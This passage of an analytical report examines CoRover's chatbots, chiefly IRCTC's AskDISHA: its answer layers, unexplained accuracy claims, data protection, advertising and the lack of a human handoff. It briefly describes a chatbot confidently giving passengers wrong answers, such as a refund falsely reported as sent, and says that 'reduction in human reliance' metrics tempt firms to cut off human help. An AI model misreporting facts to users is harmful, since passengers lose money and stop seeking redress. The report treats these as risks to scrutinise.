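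The newspaper Amar Ujala ran a third chatbot, Sarathi, which drew only on government sources and the paper's own reporting and declined unrelated questions. The paper's digital head told Vijay (2025), in *Using AI chatbot to boost user experience at Maha Kumbh*, that queries increased dramatically after the crush on 29 January and that more users came back. This suggests that Sahayata opened when pilgrims were especially keen for information, even though the largest crowds had gone.

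### CoRover's other public-sector assistants

CoRover has built several other assistants for public services. AskSarkar answers questions about government schemes, such as how to apply for a scholarship or check a provident fund balance. Kaushal Mitra answers questions about Skill India, the national job-training programme, by text, voice or video. Ask Vaani gives travel information in English and Kannada to passengers of KSRTC, the state bus company in Karnataka. CoRover's page describes an insurance assistant for Max Life, a private company, but none for the state-owned Life Insurance Corporation (LIC). Ask Maitri, built for the gas supplier IGL, does the most. Customers can use it to report a leak or check a bill, and it opens a service ticket in IGL's system. It also works by text message without the internet and includes a live chat with staff. An IGL manager said CoRover's system had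 answered more than a million queries since February 2020, with over 80% "excellent feedback".

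## His lessons on reliability, trust, data and human help, tested

When clients complained about an answer in CoRover's early years, Sabharwal reminded them that their own staff had supplied it. Gupta, in *AI is Here to Cut Costs, Not to Replace Manpower*, quotes him saying at a 2024 summit that he used to tell clients "we don't manufacture answers", "but now we do." Generated answers let a chatbot handle questions nobody prepared for, but they also introduce a new source of error. CoRover tries to limit this risk by using them only after trying simpler methods.

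### Prepared answers first

CoRover's *About Us* lists four numbered layers: classic language processing, retrieval, general language models and the internet. The company doesn't describe how a question moves through them, but the numbering suggests that each layer handles what the previous one couldn't.

Suppose a passenger asks what it costs to cancel a waitlisted ticket. The first layer compares the question with a list of known ones and returns IRCTC's approved text if one matches. If nothing matches, the second layer searches documents such as the refund rules, and a language model writes a reply from the passages found. CoRover calls this layer "agentic", which usually means the software can choose what to look up and search again if the first results are poor. The third layer relies on what a general model learned in training, which may be out of date. The fourth searches the internet,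 where an old blog post about refunds could rank above IRCTC's current rule.

The main risk with prepared answers is that the software picks the wrong one, whereas a model that generates its own reply can interpret the question correctly and still get the charge wrong. Prepared answers are also cheap, and someone can find and correct the text when one is wrong. The 2018 AskDISHA relied almost entirely on prepared answers, and an IRCTC official said the company would keep adding questions and answers, Zee Business reported at the launch.

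The weak point is deciding how close a match is close enough. If the software is too lenient, passengers get a confident answer to a question they didn't ask, and if it is too strict, more questions pass to the layers that generate their own answers. AskDISHA originally avoided this choice by making passengers confirm the question. Sabharwal told Mitra in 2023 that companies and consumers had since become "okay" with assistants being wrong. That is a risky assumption for a chatbot that explains refunds, though it may be true of one that recommends shoes.

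It is unclear which layers AskDISHA uses today. The generative layer that IRCTC added in December 2024 seems to be the second layer, and a railway has little reason to turn on the fourth. In TechGraph's *India’s BharatGPT Moment*, Sabharwal named only classic language processing, retrieval, generative AI, guardrails (rules that block unsuitable replies) and content checks.

### What "90% accurate" means

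The reported accuracy figure has hardly changed since the launch. It was 90% in December 2018, according to MediaNews4U's *IRCTC’s AI-driven ChatBot AskDisha opens up for advertising* (2018). Microsoft gave the same figure in January 2021, and it also appears in an undated testimonial on CoRover's website. After the 2025 pilgrimage, Sabharwal told Analytics Insight that CoRover's systems were more than 90% accurate. Over that period, AskDISHA went from a list of questions in English to a voice service that sells tickets and writes its own replies. A regularly measured rate should have varied more, so the 90% looks like a round number that people kept repeating.

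None of these sources defines accuracy. The best clue is Sabharwal's remark to Mitra that one sample phrase per intent was enough for 90%, which suggests he was counting how often the software recognised what the user was asking. In the 2018 version, accuracy might have meant only that the right question appeared among the suggestions. A chatbot could do well on either measure and still give an outdated answer. For bookings, the only useful measure is whether the passenger got the right ticket for the right date.

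Sabharwal also told Analytics Insight that CoRover had reached 100% in "a few critical use cases", and told TechGraph that it had signed contracts promising 99% to 100% and "delivered". He named no clients and described no tests. A perfect score is believable for a narrow job such as reading out a PNR's status, where the software copies a record. How much a perfect score shows also depends on the size of the test. A system that gets one question in a hundred wrong still has about a 5% chance of answering 300 test questions without a mistake.

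Even a chatbot with good accuracy makes many errors at railway scale. If AskDISHA answered 50,000 queries a day, roughly its early traffic, 90% accuracy would mean 5,000 wrong answers a day, or about 1.8 million a year. At the 150,000 daily queries that Microsoft reported, the same accuracy would mean 15,000 wrong answers a day.

Some of these errors do more harm than others. A passenger can check a train time on another website or at the station, though someone who doesn't check may miss the train. Only the companies handling the payment can see what happened to a refund, so a passenger who is wrongly told that the money is on its way may stop chasing it. One who gets the wrong cancellation deadline may lose most of the fare. After a booking error, the passenger has already paid, and the right train may be full by the time they notice.

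The National Consumer Helpline's *Success Story #2920000* describes a customer who paid ₹2,055 for a train ticket in April 2019. The transaction failed, and almost two years later the money had not come back. The booking agency supplied a reference number for the refund, but the bank could find no payment under it. The helpline doesn't name the agency, and nothing connects the case to AskDISHA. But a chatbot that accurately repeated the agency's record would have told this customer that the refund had gone through, even though the money had not arrived.

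An overall rate can also hide failures of this kind. If refunds made up a tenth of all questions, a chatbot that got 95% of the other questions right but only 45% of the refund questions would still score 90% overall.

### Whose trust CoRover had to win

Sabharwal's lesson on trust is mostly about clients. He told Gupta in 2025 that many businesses had doubted whether AI assistants were reliable, so CoRover ran pilot projects to show them results in user engagement, support efficiency and cost. He gave TechGraph similar advice, which was to start with something like customer support and then add sales, as AskDISHA did.

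CoRover also asked clients to take little financial risk. In exchange4media's *BharatGPT Founder's Warning* (2026), Sabharwal described the offer as "you pay us only when you make money", save money or have happy customers. IRCTC paid nothing and received what Sabharwal called a major portion of the advertising revenue, so its decision to take the chatbot is weak evidence that it thought the answers were reliable.

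The main evidence on passengers' trust is the 85% positive feedback rate given in both Microsoft's release and the testimonial. Neither gives the number of respondents or the question they were asked. In December 2018, CoRover reported 150,000 pieces of feedback on 2 million queries, or about one for every 13, and said "most of them were positive". Passengers who didn't get help from the chatbot and phoned the helpline may not have left feedback, and a passenger can be pleased with a quick, polite answer that later proves wrong.

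These figures are hard to check because nobody appears to have published an independent test of AskDISHA's answers or a survey of its users. The claim of more than 90% accuracy also appears in *ASKDISHA 2.0 AND DIGISAATHI* on the government's India Science, Technology and Innovation Portal, but the listing reads like CoRover's own marketing and cites no test. Urban Acres mentioned that some early users had trouble with Tatkal waitlist preferences and extra chatbot fees, which it attributed to glitches, but it gave no names or numbers. The small number of published complaints might mean that the service works well, or that passengers blame IRCTC in general when something goes wrong.

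### What protects passengers' data

Sabharwal told Analytics Insight that CoRover uses role-based access, audit trails and "zero data leakage guarantees". Role-based access means an employee's job determines which records they can open. Someone who handles refunds might see a booking and its payment but not the passenger's other chats. An audit trail records who opened what and when. It won't stop an employee from snooping, but it makes snooping easier to detect if someone checks the log.

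CoRover also offers to install its software on a client's own computers. Conversations then need not leave the client's control, though the client has to keep those computers secure. In 2021, AskDISHA ran on Microsoft's cloud instead. That was not necessarily worse, because Microsoft had experience with security, while Sabharwal admitted to Mitra that his team was "very new" to it when the chatbot launched. The option to use a client's own computers protects railway passengers only if IRCTC has taken it up since.

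No company can prove zero leakage, because a leak can go unnoticed. The phrase may have a narrower meaning, such as a promise that clients' data won't reach an outside supplier of AI models. That promise would be useful because CoRover's platform uses other companies' models alongside BharatGPT. Its value would then depend on what CoRover owes a client if it breaks the promise, and Sabharwal gave no terms.

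Controls on staff also don't stop a stranger from logging in as the passenger. AskDISHA lets people book with an OTP instead of an IRCTC password, and CoRover lists booking history, e-tickets and saved passengers among the chatbot's features. If the same OTP opens all of these, a scammer who persuades someone to read it out could learn when a whole family will be away from home. Passwords are risky too, because people reuse them and enter them on fake login pages. A second check before showing old bookings would reduce the risk without making tickets harder to buy.

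Sabharwal told exchange4media in September 2026 that AI companies should act as custodians of people's data. "Your data, you're creating this content, you own it," he said. At a summit session seven months earlier, transcribed in the Digital Watch Observatory's *Need and Impact of Full Stack Sovereign AI by CoRover BharatGPT* (2026), he said BharatGPT belonged to all of India because everyone had contributed "their language and voice". These positions are consistent only if the contributors knew they were contributing and could refuse. CoRover had also wanted data from its free service for IRCTC, but on neither occasion does Sabharwal explain whether passengers' chats helped to train BharatGPT.

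#### Advertising and the 2022 tender

CoRover opened AskDISHA to advertisers less than two months after the launch. MediaNews4U reported that Sabharwal offered them a potential audience of 120 million visitors a month and said that ads could be "contextually targeted". He also said that 66.8% of the queries came from men and that 75% of users were between 18 and 35.

The first AskDISHA needed no login to answer questions, so CoRover probably got these figures from a web-analytics service that estimates age and sex from browsing. Totals like these don't identify anyone. Contextual advertising can also be fairly harmless, since showing travel insurance next to a question about cancellations doesn't require knowing anything about the person asking. It is more troubling when the question is sensitive, such as one about the fare concession for cancer patients. Sabharwal told Mitra that advertising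 earned more than subscriptions would have, which gave CoRover and IRCTC a reason to keep people chatting. By 2023 only three of CoRover's clients used the advertising model, and it is unclear whether AskDISHA still carries ads.

On 29 July 2022 IRCTC invited bids from consultants to help it make money from passenger and freight customers' data. It aimed to earn up to ₹1,000 crore (₹10 billion), according to Onmanorama (2022), a news site. That is about 70% of the revenue of IRCTC's whole internet ticketing business in 2024-25. Government sources told Onmanorama that the consultant would only advise on improving the business and planning for future opportunities. Privacy groups objected, and a parliamentary committee summoned IRCTC's managers, who told it on 26 August that they had withdrawn the tender, The Tribune reported.

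The Tribune's report cited privacy concerns, but IRCTC told the stock exchanges that it had withdrawn the tender because the government had withdrawn its data protection bill (Business Today, 2022). On that reasoning, the plan could return once India had a data protection law. There is no sign that CoRover had any part in the tender, but the episode shows that a supplier's security controls can't determine what the data's owner decides to do with it.

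#### A law without a regulator

India passed the Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act in August 2023 and issued the rules in November 2025. An organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must give people a separate, clear notice of the purpose, according to the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025). It must also tell them about breaches and, within 90 days, answer requests to see, correct or erase their data. Failing to take reasonable security measures can cost it up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion).

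For AskDISHA, that organisation is presumably IRCTC, with CoRover processing data on its behalf. If CoRover used the chats for its own purposes, such as training a model, it could take on the same duties.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. Bar and Bench reported that the rules setting up the regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect at once, but the government delayed those on notice and security by 18 months. They start on 13 May 2027, according to the lawyer Bhumi Sharma's *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*. Weaker rules from 2011 still apply until then, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Since November 2026, companies have been able to apply to become "consent managers", which will let people review and withdraw their permissions in one place, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026).

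The Data Protection Board still had no chairperson or members in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). The ministry had invited applications in May. Sabharwal told TechGraph that CoRover already complies with the Act and holds several international security certificates. The company may well have prepared early, but no regulator can yet check its compliance.

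### Reaching a person

CoRover sells live chat that lets users move from the chatbot to a person. Its page about its partnership with IRCTC, under which the two sell AI products to other organisations, lists this as "Human/Agent Handoff". In a typical handoff, an employee takes over when the software fails or the user asks for a person, and can see the conversation so far.

AskDISHA itself probably doesn't offer a live agent. CoRover's list of AskDISHA 2.0 features doesn't include one, though the list ends with "and more" and may be incomplete. In an announcement carried by Travel Heights, IRCTC praised the chatbot for answering "without the need for human agent intervention".

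The 139 helpline, a separate service, does combine automation with human agents. Callers speak to an automated system that can search the reservation system and other railway databases. According to IRCTC, the helpline took about 2.5 lakh (250,000) calls a day in the financial year 2023-24, and agents handled 14% to 15% of them. That is 35,000 to 37,500 calls a day, which would require at least 350 agents on duty, assuming each handles 100 calls per shift. The helpline also registered about 6,500 complaints a day.

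IRCTC describes this as an 85% automation rate, meaning that 85% of calls didn't go to an agent. Some of those callers may have hung up without an answer. IRCTC puts abandoned calls at about 1%, but it doesn't define them, and they may include only people who gave up while waiting for an agent. Even with this much automation, tens of thousands of callers a day reached a person.

A similar service for AskDISHA would be expensive. AskDISHA received 306,000 queries a day in August 2022, and sending 14% to 15% of them to staff would have added about 43,000 to 46,000 cases a day. The real number would be lower because one passenger often sends several queries, and IRCTC could reduce it further by limiting live chat to failed payments and missing refunds.

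Sabharwal's own measures of success give companies a reason to limit human help. One that he gave Analytics Insight was a "reduction in human reliance", which a company can achieve either by solving more problems or by hiding the live chat button. CoRover's offer to charge clients only when they save money creates the same temptation, although tying payment to happy customers should reduce it. A safer measure would count only passengers whose problem was solved and who didn't have to ask again elsewhere.

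His reply is that automation lets people do more. In 2024 he told Gupta that a company that only cuts staff doesn't want to grow, though he accepted that AI could replace a few jobs. At the February summit he argued that if AI solves problems faster, "we will solve more problems." By September 2026 he was telling exchange4media that jobs would be displaced and that society might have to rethink why people work. He has also told TechGraph that clients cut costs by 70%, which would be hard to do in customer support without paying for fewer hours of work.

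The argument that automation frees staff for hard cases still holds for the railways. Passengers don't need a trained agent to tell them a PNR's status, and each such call that software handles gives staff more time to help people whose money is missing. But this works only if the hard cases reach staff. Without a handoff, a passenger whose refund AskDISHA can't trace has to leave the chat, phone 139 and explain the problem again.
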